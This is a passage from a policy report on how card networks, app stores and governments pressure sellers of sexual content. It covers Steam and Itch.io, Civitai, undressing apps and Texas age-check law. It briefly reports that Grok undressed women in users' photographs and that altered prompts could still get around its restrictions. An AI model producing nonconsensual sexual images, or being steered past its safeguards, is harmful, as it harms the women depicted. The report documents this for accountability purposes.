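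The adult code could also let her bank protect her. The bank knows her date of birth, and code 5967 marks the seller as an adult business, so a bank that issues debit cards to teenagers could decline every charge with that code. Visa notes that its member banks already use category codes to manage risk. But the block would fail if she used her father's card or if the service was registered as ordinary software.

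### What Visa can detect

Visa says that it cannot see which goods or services people buy, but that its AI tools and "hundreds of risk indicators" help it find illegal activity. Both claims can be true because the tools look for suspicious sellers. Visa can compare a seller's payment patterns with those of similar businesses, or notice that a supposed software company runs a pornographic website, without knowing what any one customer bought.

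In Visa's example of its work against illegal adult content, police in the Asia-Pacific region told the company about a seller of nonconsensual material. Visa identified the acquirers that served the seller and told them to bring the seller into compliance promptly or stop processing its payments. Visa does not say whether its own tools had detected anything before the police contacted it.

The same methods could expose a companion service that advertises sexual characters while using the merchant code for ordinary software. But Visa would need the service, a parent or the police to tell it that a particular subscriber was 14 or that her conversations had turned sexual.

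Visa's limited view of individual sales would not be a complete defence in the Fleites case either. The plaintiffs rely on warnings about MindGeek's business as a whole, including PayPal's withdrawal and the campaigners' letters, which Visa could understand without seeing individual purchases.

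## Steam and Itch.io: payment pressure on lawful games

In July 2025, Steam and Itch.io removed or hid thousands of sexual games after their payment processors objected. The card networks' consent rules protect performers, and a game with invented characters has none. Valve, which owns Steam, said the processors had cited a Mastercard rule, but Mastercard said it had not required any restrictions.

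### One campaign and two stores

The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game about rape and incest. It was sold on Steam, a store for PC games, and briefly on Itch.io, a marketplace for independent developers. In April 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the objectification of women and the sexualisation of girls, asked both stores to ban the game. Itch.io banned it, and the developers withdrew it from Steam under pressure, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

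Collective Shout then turned to the stores' payment processors, publishing an open letter on 11 July about games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse. In the letter, which the games retailer Eneba quoted, the group asked payment firms to "demonstrate corporate social responsibility" and stop processing payments for Steam, Itch.io and any similar platform. A processor that fully complied would have stopped handling payments for every game in both stores.

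Four days later, Steam banned content that might break the standards of its payment processors and "related card networks and banks", according to the rule as reproduced by Know Your Meme. Steam's owner, Valve, told 404 Media that it was retiring some games because losing a payment method would prevent customers from buying anything else. It notified the developers and offered them credits towards listing another game. Valve did not answer when 404 Media asked where developers could find the processors' rules.

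Itch.io went further on 23 July, when it hid all adult content from its browse and search pages without warning creators. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), the company explained that Steam approves every product page before publication and so knew which games to remove. Itch.io has more than two million pages, anyone can add one, and it did not consider creators' own tags reliable enough to identify adult content. It also said that, as a small company, it had "limited ability to 'push back'". Losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many creators.

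GameGrin, a small games site, reported that Steam removed about 500 games. Dodds's report for the *Independent*, *‘Financial companies shouldn’t be in this position’*, put the total affected across both stores at more than 20,000. If both figures are right, Itch.io accounted for nearly all the affected games. It hid most of their pages from search and permanently removed only some, and customers kept access to what they had bought. The affected games included *Mouthwashing*, a critically praised Swedish horror game about the consequences of rape.

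Itch.io began restoring free adult games to its search pages on 31 July, while still negotiating with payment processors over paid ones. It also suspended Stripe payments for adult content and began looking for processors willing to handle it. An AI companion service under the same pressure could keep sexual chat on its free tier and remove it only from the paid one.

### What Rule 5.12.7 forbids

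In summer 2025, Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, "Illegal or Brand-damaging Transactions", barred any sale that was illegal or that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation", might damage Mastercard's goodwill or reflect badly on its trademarks (Mastercard, 2025). The rule covered any product or service that "is patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", such as images of nonconsensual sex, sexual exploitation of a minor and bestiality. It also covered "any other material that the Corporation deems unacceptable to sell" under its brand.

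Part of this wording resembles the American legal test for obscenity, which also requires that material be patently offensive and lack serious value. But Mastercard, rather than a court, decides what violates Rule 5.12.7, so a game that is lawful to sell to adults can still break it. The reference to artistic value should protect a game like *Mouthwashing*, but someone has to play the game to judge that, and a keyword search for "rape" would return both *Mouthwashing* and *No Mercy*.

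Mastercard enforces the rule against the acquirer, which it can charge $200,000 for each offending seller. If the acquirer can prove that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard notified it, Mastercard may instead charge $2,500 a day. An acquirer that does not promptly stop a violation may also have to pay for an outside audit. Mastercard may add the seller to MATCH, a database that acquirers check before accepting new customers.

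Suppose an acquirer keeps five cents from each sale of a $10 game. It would need four million sales to earn back a single $200,000 charge. Dropping a few hundred obscure games costs it almost nothing by comparison, even if it thinks Mastercard would probably have allowed them.

Mastercard (2026) has since extended the rule's wording to images "generated by artificial intelligence or other algorithmic means". The June 2026 version also lists "the unauthorized synthetic depiction of a real person's likeness" as an example of offensive material. A companion service that sells sexual images of a character copied from a real person now clearly risks breaking the rule. It is less clear whether text chat with an invented character would break it, but the rule covers services as well as images, and Mastercard still has sole discretion.

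### Mastercard's denial and Valve's reply

On 1 August 2025, Mastercard said in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* that it had not "evaluated any game or required restrictions of any activity" on game platforms. It added that it allowed all lawful purchases and required sellers to have controls against unlawful ones.

Valve replied the same day in a statement added to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). It said Mastercard had communicated with payment processors and their acquiring banks, but not directly with Valve, despite Valve's request. Valve had told the processors that its policy since 2018 was to try to distribute legal games. According to Valve, the processors rejected that answer, citing Rule 5.12.7 and possible harm to Mastercard's brand.

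Both accounts can be true. A processor that receives complaints about a store can read the rule, see the possible charge and demand changes without an order from Mastercard. The store then removes whatever might offend the processor. Because each company guesses cautiously at what the next one will accept, the result can be stricter than anything Mastercard would have required. Neither company published what Mastercard told the processors, so it is unclear whether Mastercard merely reminded them of the rule or pressed them to act.

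Mastercard says it allows all lawful purchases, but one of its rules lets it refuse lawful sales that harm its brand.

A 2026 dispute about e-cigarettes shows more clearly how Mastercard communicates with acquirers. In May it sent them an update on American vaping rules and warned that it would investigate sellers of unauthorised products. After complaints, Hall (2026), Mastercard's general counsel, wrote that the company had "simply reminded" acquirers of the law and had not asked them to change their relationship with any lawful seller. She also said Mastercard was temporarily pausing any penalties to give acquirers more time to comply. A reminder backed by penalties can make a bank drop a lawful customer, although Hall does not say that any bank did. Acquirers can check whether regulators have authorised a vaping product, but they have no comparable list for judging the artistic value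 of a game.

### The arguments for and against the removals

Collective Shout argues that companies are responsible for what they profit from, even when it is legal. In an interview with TweakTown, the group said that objectifying portrayals of women harm their health and status and drive men's violence against them. The most obvious benefit it named was that major platforms no longer hosted games "glorifying rape and sexual violence against us". It also welcomed the standard the payment processors had set.

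A payment firm is not obliged to wait for a court before it stops serving a customer. Visa's early appeal to neutrality over Pornhub did nothing for Serena Fleites, whose video stayed in circulation for years. An invented game character cannot be a victim in the way she was. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* also distinguishes the games from AI image models that people had used to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Collective Shout's argument about the games therefore depends on the games' effect on players and on attitudes to women, which is harder to establish than harm to someone in a video.

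Fight for the Future, an American digital-rights group, calls the removals "financial censorship" in its petition *Don't Let MasterCard and Visa Censor Games*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties organisation, argued more broadly in the 2015 Backpage case that internet companies and the financial institutions behind them have "tremendous power" over what people can say and read online.

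The creators' complaint about procedure is persuasive even to someone who wants *No Mercy* gone. Itch.io gave its creators no warning. Those whose pages it removed permanently could reply to an email from the store, but the store itself was waiting for Stripe and PayPal to decide what they would accept. Steam's developers received notice but had no contract with the bank or card network whose rule they had supposedly broken. Valve could not get Mastercard to talk to it, so a single developer had little hope of doing so. A fair system would at least tell creators which content broke which rule and let them ask someone with authority to reconsider.

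The removals also affected both adults and children, because the processors objected to the games' content, not to who bought them. In Australia, Steam later took a different approach and asked users to prove they were adults by linking a credit card. Plunkett (2026), in *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults*, objected that millions of Australians do not have one. This has the weaknesses of any card check, but it keeps the games available to adults who can pass it.

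A companion service that lets users create characters would be in much the same position as Itch.io. If it had a million characters and a week to satisfy its processor, it would probably disable sexual chat for everyone. This would protect a 14-year-old user even though no one had checked her age, but adults would lose the chat too.

### When the pressure comes from an official

As a private group, Collective Shout is free to ask a payment firm to drop any customer, but a government official who does the same may violate the First Amendment. In 2015 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, applied this limit to an official's pressure on Visa and Mastercard to drop Backpage, a classified-advertising website with an adult section.

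On 29 June 2015, Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to both card networks on official stationery, telling them to "cease and desist" from letting customers use their cards for advertisements on sites like Backpage. He had already sued Craigslist over similar advertisements and lost. His letter cited the federal money-laundering law and asked each company to name a contact within a week. A member of his staff had suggested threatening the companies with "reminders" of their own potential liability. Within two days, Dart announced that both networks had cut off Backpage. This stopped their card payments for all eleven types of advertisement on the site, only one of which was adult.

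Visa said in an affidavit that it had not felt threatened, but Posner (2015), in *Backpage.com, LLC v. Thomas J. Dart*, gave more weight to its internal messages. In one, an employee wrote that Sheriff Dart's hints "could easily be taken for blackmail". The card networks had also received complaints from private citizens, but they acted only after Dart's letter.

The judge also explained that companies as large as Visa and Mastercard would give in to a county sheriff because lawsuits and bad publicity could cost them far more than losing Backpage's business. Backpage's total revenue in 2014 was about $135 million, only 0.6% of the two networks' combined revenue of more than $22 billion. Even if customers had paid Backpage entirely by card, the networks would have kept only a small fee from those payments. A network asked to drop a small companion service would face a similar choice.

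Posner distinguished between trying to convince a company and trying to coerce it. Dart could denounce Backpage as a private citizen and express his distaste for it as sheriff, but he could not threaten the networks with prosecution to stop lawful speech. This applied even if the threat was empty or he would only urge others to prosecute. EFF reported that the court ordered him to end the campaign.

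The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* in May 2024. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, accused Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, of pressing insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its views. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as quoted by the Free Speech Center. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that courts must distinguish permissible attempts to convince from forbidden attempts to coerce.

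The NRA only had to make a plausible allegation at that stage, and the Second Circuit dismissed its suit in 2025, according to the reference article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. But the Supreme Court's statement of the law still applies, and it is consistent with the older finding in *Carlin v. Mountain States* that a prosecutor's threat had turned a phone company's disconnection into state action.

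Backpage and the NRA both sued officials. Valve did not say that an official had threatened its processors, so those cases would not help a developer whose game Steam removed.

### The fair-banking measures

Six days after Mastercard's statement about the games, the US government began putting the opposite pressure on financial firms. *Executive Order 14331* (Trump, 2025) directed bank regulators to act against "politicized or unlawful debanking", which it defines to include restricting services because of a customer's lawful business activities, if the firm "disagrees with or disfavors" them for political reasons. The definition covers banks and any "other financial services provider", a phrase broad enough to include a payment processor.

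The order works through government agencies, however. Covington (2025), a law firm, reads it as covering five federal financial regulators and the Small Business Administration. The order gave the regulators 120 days to look for institutions with debanking policies and 180 days to remove reputation risk from their manuals. It also states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government or anyone else, so a game developer could not use it to sue Mastercard.

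In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, turned part of the order into a binding rule. Their *Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) bars the two agencies from criticising or penalising a bank over reputation risk. Reputation risk here means a threat to the bank's public image that is not clearly tied to its financial condition, and the ban took effect on 9 June, according to Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). The agencies also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's constitutionally protected speech, according to the abstract on congress.wiki. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February.

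Examiners can still ask about credit, liquidity, market and operational risks, which the agencies consider easier to measure, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). The rule also binds only the regulators. Mastercard can still charge an acquirer $200,000 for a sale that hurts Mastercard's reputation, even though an OCC examiner may no longer tell that acquirer that a sexual game or chatbot is bad for its reputation.

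In March 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, describe the letters as a meaningful expansion of the government's campaign. The FTC (2026) warned Visa not to deny customers service over their political or religious views or "countenance unlawful debanking" by banks in its network. Ferguson also criticised "overzealous activists" and said that companies could face investigation if they refused service contrary to their own terms.

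PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games* says the warning about member banks closely fits what happened to Steam. The article also mentions an OCC report that listed adult entertainment among nine industries whose access to services the largest banks had restricted. But Ferguson's main concern was political and religious views, and a processor that drops a rape-themed game can say it acted for commercial reasons. Mastercard's terms also reserve sole discretion over its brand, so it is hard to argue that a removal under Rule 5.12.7 broke those terms. The FTC could still argue that the practice was unfair, but that argument is less certain.

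Ferguson and Dart both used their office to warn payment firms of legal trouble in their letters. But Ferguson wanted the firms to keep serving lawful customers, while Dart wanted them to stop, and the Backpage ruling concerned threats that suppress speech.

### What an official could ask about a companion service

Applied to companion services, the court decisions and the banking rule would probably lead to these answers.

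| What the official does | Likely answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criticises a companion service in public or asks Visa how it classifies one | Allowed | Persuasion without a threat |
| Sends an acquirer evidence that a service is breaking an age-check law | Allowed | The request concerns illegal sales, which network rules already forbid |
| Tells Mastercard to drop all companion services and hints at prosecution | Forbidden | Coercion that would stop lawful speech |
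| As an OCC or FDIC examiner, urges a bank to drop a lawful service because of bad publicity | Forbidden | The 2026 rule on reputation risk |
| As a bank examiner, asks about a service's chargebacks or legal compliance | Allowed | Financial and legal risks remain part of supervision |

A state official's request to a payment firm is easier to justify when it is narrow. Suppose an official finds that a service has sexual conversations with users who say they are 14, in breach of state law. The official could send the evidence to the service's acquirer and ask what it intends to do under Visa's requirement that sellers follow local law. The official would have a much weaker case for asking the acquirer to drop every romantic chatbot, because adults have a right to lawful conversations, including sexual ones.

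The official could also ask Visa or Mastercard to require age checks at companion services, as Mastercard already does for American online gambling sites. The networks could refuse, and the official could not threaten to punish them for it. To make the checks compulsory, a legislature would have to pass a law that could survive a First Amendment challenge.

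## Sexual deepfake tools: asking payment firms and app stores to enforce consent

In August 2025, attorneys general from across the United States asked payment firms to stop serving businesses that sell sexual deepfakes, which are AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. The card networks already had rules about the consent of the people depicted, which was also missing in Serena Fleites's case. Testing whether an app undresses people in photographs is also much easier than checking a customer's age.

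### The attorneys general's letter

On 22 August 2025 the state attorneys general wrote to the top lawyers at Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple. They asked each company how, "if at all", it identified sellers of deepfake tools and content and cut off their payments, and asked it to commit to doing more. Some sellers displayed the companies' logos on their websites, and the attorneys general urged the companies to look for such sellers instead of waiting for reports. The letter cited the break with Pornhub and a processor's decision to drop Civitai, an AI image site, as precedents.

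The chief legal officers of 44 states and three territories signed. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) lists Kentucky, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Utah and Vermont as the lead states. Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Kansas, Montana and Texas did not sign, according to Payments Dive, and a spokesperson for Florida's attorney general said that "more needs to be done".

The letter also says that 98% of fake videos online are nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. That number comes from a 2023 infographic by the company Security Hero. It is weak support for a claim about the whole internet, but the letter's request doesn't depend on it.

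Five of the six companies did not immediately respond when Payments Dive asked for comment. Mastercard said it had "zero tolerance for unlawful activity" and investigated specific cases it saw or heard about. It did not explain how it searched for deepfake sellers, as the attorneys general wanted to know. Payment Expert reports that Visa similarly responded to the shareholder proposal about deepfakes by arguing that its existing bans on illegal activity were sufficient.

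In the letter, the signers profess "the utmost respect for the First Amendment" and make no threats. But in the South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025), Wilson, one of the signers, told the companies to stop helping deepfake sellers or "face potential legal consequences". He was in a stronger legal position than Sheriff Dart had been with Backpage, because publishing these images was by then a federal crime. But the letter also covered the tools that make them, which no state had yet banned outright.

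### What the law asks of payment firms and stores

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms that mainly host users' content until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing an image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. The Act places no specific duties on payment firms, as Payment Expert's *US Attorneys General press payments firms to act on AI image monetisation* points out, so the attorneys general were relying on the networks' own rules.

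App stores probably have no duty under the Act either. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) reason in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* that a store hosts the app, not the images people make with it. Many of the apps also fall outside the Act because they give the finished picture to the user without publishing it. A woman can use the Act to make a social network take down a fake nude, but not to make Apple drop the app that produced it or Visa stop serving the seller.

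California went further with AB 621, in force since 1 January 2026. It creates civil liability for anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making or sharing of such images, in the words of the California Senate Judiciary Committee. According to a California Legislature analysis, the law was meant to reach payment processors, among other businesses. Under an earlier version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a firm that received evidence against a deepfake service and kept serving it for 30 days would be presumed to have acted knowingly or recklessly.

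The law also defines consent in a way that a payment processor could check. Under the California Legislature's *CA AB621*, the depicted person must sign a plain-language agreement that describes the sexual material in general terms. But the bill defines a "deepfake pornography service" by the service's primary purpose, so an app that people mostly use for jokes could fall outside the definition.

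### Civitai loses its card processor

On Civitai, people share AI image models and generate pictures with them, paying in an on-site currency called Buzz. Thousands of the models each reproduced the likeness of a particular real person. 404 Media repeatedly showed that people used the site to make nonconsensual pornography.

Civitai (2025) says payment processors told the company in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. It tried a compromise that spring. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, stopped people earning money from content showing real people, and made that content harder to find.

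The processor still pulled out, a day earlier than expected, according to Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025). The notice had warned users that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or start a membership by card. Before the end of May, the site banned models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, Civitai called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

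The ban did not bring card payments back to the main site. In October, Civitai began taking cards through Stripe on a separate site, Civitai Green, which allows no sexual content. The main site kept its sexual content and had been relying on gift cards and experimenting with cryptocurrency. The number of people buying Buzz had fallen 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Some buyers may have left because of the new content rules, so the loss of card payments may not explain the whole drop.

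The restrictions also affected people who had never paid. Users could earn free credits, called Blue Buzz, by taking part in the site, but from October they could spend them only on non-sexual images. Civitai said this was essential for bringing card payments back safely, and that it would also deter people from using free credits to test its safety systems with harmful requests. Payment firms gained influence over the free tier because Civitai wanted its paying customers to be able to use cards again.

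If Civitai's account is right, the processors were asking for much more than consent. The site stopped hosting models of real people in May, but in October adults still could not pay by card for sexual images of invented characters. A ban on sexual businesses also may not protect the people depicted. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reports that Stripe refused ordinary adult businesses while profiting from AI sites that exploited sex workers' images.

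Users copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They had started organising earlier in May, when Civitai first signalled new rules, and Civitai then gave uploaders a short period before it removed the files. This warning, which Itch.io's creators did not get, gave users time to save material that the ban was supposed to remove.

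### Grok and the app stores

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users of the social network X can call on it in replies to posts. Around the end of 2025, users found that it would edit photographs posted there to undress the women in them. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour at the peak.

In January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores until Musk dealt with the problem. Leaving the apps up, they wrote, would "make a mockery of your moderation practices". *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, also contrasts the stores' inaction with how quickly they removed apps used to report immigration enforcement after the Department of Homeland Security pressured them.

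X first limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers. The tools still worked in X's Grok tab and in the separate Grok app, as MacRumors reported in *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). A subscription may help identify the person making the image, but it doesn't show that the woman in it consented. X later said it would stop Grok from putting real people into bikinis and other revealing clothes.

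Neither store removed either app, but Apple had acted in private, as it told the senators in a letter of 30 January that NBC News later obtained. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found both apps in breach of its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. Apple rejected xAI's first changes as inadequate, then decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. It rejected Grok's next submission too and warned that it could remove the app, before approving a later version.

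Apple's review of updates gave it several chances to check xAI's work, and it could request a specific fix without cutting off every Grok user. The fix was incomplete at first, and NBC News found that altered prompts could still get around some restrictions. By the spring, Grok's own apps refused to undress women in tests by the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates technology companies. But Uncensored AI, another app Apple distributed, used Grok to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a topless image. Its developer said he had not known that Grok could do this, and he tightened the settings.

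### Counting undressing apps

The Tech Transparency Project twice counted undressing apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. It published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January 2026. Its staff had searched the stores for terms like "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list CNBC supplied. It published *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April. This time the staff used new accounts, entered seven search terms and tested the top ten results for each.

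Both times the testers uploaded AI-generated images of women who do not exist and used only free features. If an app had no free features, they could count it based on the templates it displayed. The totals include apps that would only put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing, not only apps that produce nudes.

Daffalla and colleagues examined face-swap apps, which put one person's face on another's body. They found 420 and could test 155, since many of the others did not work or did not let users supply both pictures. On each app, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated images that varied in sex and skin tone. The swap worked for every pair on 109 apps and for some pairs on 16, while 30 apps blocked every swap.

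| Count | Google Play | Apple's App Store | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | 55 apps | 47 apps | 31 by Google, 27 or 28 by Apple |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | 20 of 49 | 18 of 46 | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple |
| Daffalla and colleagues, May 2026 | 41 of 70 | 68 of 85 | Not reported |

In January, the investigators found 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores. The April search covered fewer results, so its smaller numbers are not evidence of progress. The stores removed many apps soon after receiving a list, but a simple search a few months later still turned up plenty.

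The 64 apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $35 million, and much of that may have come from customers who never used the apps to digitally undress anyone. The two companies also sold advertisements for some of the apps, and these advertisements appeared in searches for terms like "deepfake" and "adult AI". In May 2026, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 organisations that called on state attorneys general to take legal action against both companies.

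The stores cannot find these apps by reading their listings. None of the face-swap apps' descriptions mentioned making nudes. The terms of service of 38 apps required the consent of people in the photographs, but those apps were no more likely than the others to have a working filter. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes apps that look harmless in Apple's store but are advertised elsewhere as tools for making sexual images.

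In the face-swap tests, 59% of the apps from Google's store failed completely, compared with 80% of those from Apple's. Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content, while Apple had no specific rule of that kind, which Daffalla and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. They recommend that the stores adopt such a rule and regularly test a sample of apps themselves.

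### Why consent is easier to enforce here than age

In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial undressing app on photographs of their female classmates and shared the results. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out that the girls had never used the app, so no check on its users could have protected them. An adult who passed an age check could have made the same pictures.

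To protect those girls, a store has to know what the app does, which it can find out by testing the app on one photograph of a woman. If the app undresses the woman in the picture, it will probably do the same for other customers. A store can't use a similar test to find out how old a companion app's next subscriber will be.

The law is also simpler to apply. Sexual conversation with a chatbot may be lawful for one subscriber and forbidden for another who pays the same price, whereas nonconsensual sexual images are unacceptable whoever buys them. The legal status of the tools that make these images is less settled. Minnesota passed the first state ban on undressing apps in April 2026, and Daffalla and colleagues expect such laws to face First Amendment challenges. They also describe a ban that the European Union had provisionally agreed by May 2026, which covers undressing apps and other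 AI apps that lack safeguards against making such images.

A teenager who enjoys a companion service is unlikely to report it, but a woman who finds a fake nude of herself has a reason to complain and may well want the seller shut down. Getting anyone to act is difficult, though. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) cites research in which victims found platforms' reporting processes opaque, hostile and ineffective. She may also not know which app made the picture, and without that information neither Visa nor Apple can trace it.

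App stores can act against more face-swap apps than payment firms can. Of the 109 apps that failed every test, 61 charged for the feature, at an average of $5.47. The other 48 required no purchase, so a card network would have had no payment to block, but Apple and Google could remove all 109.

### Companions made from a photograph

Some companion apps let users build a character from a picture of anyone. According to Daffalla and colleagues, a 2026 study by Brigham, Qin and Kohno found that users could do this without the person's consent and that the apps' sexual features gave them a direct way to make nonconsensual images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a 404 Media report on a leak showing that users of an erotic chatbot had turned women's yearbook pictures into AI pornography.

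The Tech Transparency Project tested Kindroid, a companion app in Google's store, with an AI-generated photograph of a woman in a green sweater. The companion refused to send a topless selfie but did send one in a bikini. The investigators thought the bikini image broke Google's ban on apps that degrade or objectify people. Kindroid answered that its filter had worked as designed, that swimwear is not sexual content, and that users are solely responsible for what they generate. Another app, Adult AI Chat, let the testers upload a woman's photograph, write her backstory and choose "lover" as her personality. The testers could not check whether the app would undress her, because it had no free feature for generating selfies.

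A store or an acquirer could check companion apps in the same way, by uploading a photograph and asking for a nude. But it cannot tell whether a customer has permission to use a picture, which may show her own face or an ex-girlfriend's. The easiest rule to enforce would therefore forbid sexual images based on any uploaded photograph. Consenting adults would lose that feature, but a reviewer could confirm in minutes whether the rule was working.

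A service that wanted to keep the feature could ask for the kind of signed agreement California describes and identification for the person in the photograph. Mastercard already requires similar records for uploads to adult sites. A user could forge the agreement, so the service would need to confirm it with the person shown.

These rules do much less against a companion that copies a real person only in words. A user can give a chatbot his former girlfriend's name, job and manner of speaking, then have sexual conversations with it without generating any images. The Take It Down Act and the California law concern visual material, and a reviewer using a test account would not see a character that someone else had written in private. The woman would probably never find out, so she would be unlikely to complain.

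## Texas makes app stores check age

Apple and Google have long decided for themselves which apps to allow in their stores, including free ones, and how to rate them. Since June 2026, Texas has also required them to check the age of anyone in the state who opens a new account and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app.

### Who decides an app's age rating

Apple's rules ban overtly sexual or pornographic material, and Google's ban apps meant to be sexually gratifying. Both stores give apps with milder content an age rating, starting from the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Apple's questionnaire covers violence, sexual content and other matters, and Apple's reviewers can reject an app whose developer answers dishonestly. Google uses a similar questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition, a group of national rating bodies.

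In July 2025, xAI added animated companions to Grok's iPhone app. One of them, Ani, was an anime character who flirted with users and could strip to lingerie. The App Store rated Grok as suitable from age 12, and critics objected that such a character was inconsistent with both this rating and Apple's ban on sexual material. A parent who had set a child's phone to allow apps rated 12+ would have allowed Grok.

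Later that month, Apple replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+. It had announced the change in February, before Ani appeared. Developers still answer the questions that determine an app's rating.

### What SB 2420 requires

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas law, SB 2420, in May 2025. Apple had lobbied heavily against it, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, reportedly phoned Abbott to ask for a veto, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple says Texas App Store age assurance rules start tomorrow*.

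The Texas Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) requires an app store, when someone in Texas creates an account, to use a "commercially reasonable" method to place that person in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult.

The store must link a minor's account to the account of a parent or guardian, and verify that this person is an adult with legal authority to make decisions for the child. Before the minor downloads or buys an app or makes an in-app purchase, the store must ask the parent for consent through the linked account. The request must identify the app or purchase, give its age rating and the content that led to it, and explain what personal data the developer will collect. The store may not accept one approval for several downloads. The consent rule exempts certain emergency apps, such as crisis hotlines, and apps from nonprofit organisations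 that run college admission tests.

Developers must rate each app and each in-app purchase using the same four age groups. The store then sends the developer an age signal, a message with the user's age group, and reports whether a parent has consented. Developers must build a system that uses this information. They may use the data only to apply age restrictions, comply with the law and run safety features, and must delete it once they have finished verifying the user.

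The dial-a-porn rules accepted a credit card as proof of age and a subscriber's letter as permission to open the line. SB 2420 goes further by requiring evidence of a child's age and separate evidence that the person consenting is the child's parent or guardian.

Texas can sue violators under its deceptive trade practices law, but both stores and developers have defences. A store is not liable for mistakes in age checks or consent if it consistently applies widely adopted industry standards in good faith. Developers have the same defence for mistakes in age ratings, and they may rely in good faith on the store's age signal. If a developer makes an honest mistake and gives a companion app too low an age rating, and a parent approves the app because of that rating, both the developer and the store may have complied with the law.

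### A 15-year-old installs a companion app

A 15-year-old in Houston who gets an iPhone and opens an Apple account in autumn 2026 must belong to a Family Sharing group under Apple's rules for Texas accounts created since 4 June. Apple also turns on Ask to Buy, which sends her requests to a parent, and her parents cannot turn it off.

Her mother can prove that she is an adult with a credit card or government ID. Apple does not accept debit cards, according to Thurrott's *Apple Now Makes Age Verification Mandatory for Using the App Store*. Apple may also confirm an adult's age from information it already has, such as how long an account has been active, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple rolls out age verification in Texas starting today* (2026). A credit card or an old account is evidence that the woman is an adult, but it does not show that she is this girl's mother. The law requires a check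 on that too, and Apple's list of Texas requirements does not describe one.

The girl asks to download a free companion app, and her mother approves the request. When the app opens, it requests the girl's age range from Apple and receives "13 to 15." The service could now turn off its sexual characters for her.

SB 2420 does not require the service to do that. It has no rule about sexual conversation, and it lets a minor use even an adult-rated app with a parent's consent. But a service that receives the signal can no longer plausibly claim not to have known the user was a minor. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises developers to consider whether a signal that a user is under 13 triggers extra duties under the federal law on children's online privacy. For a 15-year-old, the signal's effect depends on what other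 laws require of companion services.

A week later the girl wants the $9.99 monthly subscription, which her mother has to approve separately. If the girl then buys four packs of credits at $0.99 each, her mother will have given six approvals in all. The law does not mention automatic renewals. It requires consent for each purchase "sought by the minor", which probably does not describe a charge that recurs without the girl doing anything, so one approval could cover many months.

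The steps would be similar on an Android phone. Google tells developers that the approval screen will show an in-app item's age rating if the app sells the item through Google Play Billing, Google's payment system.

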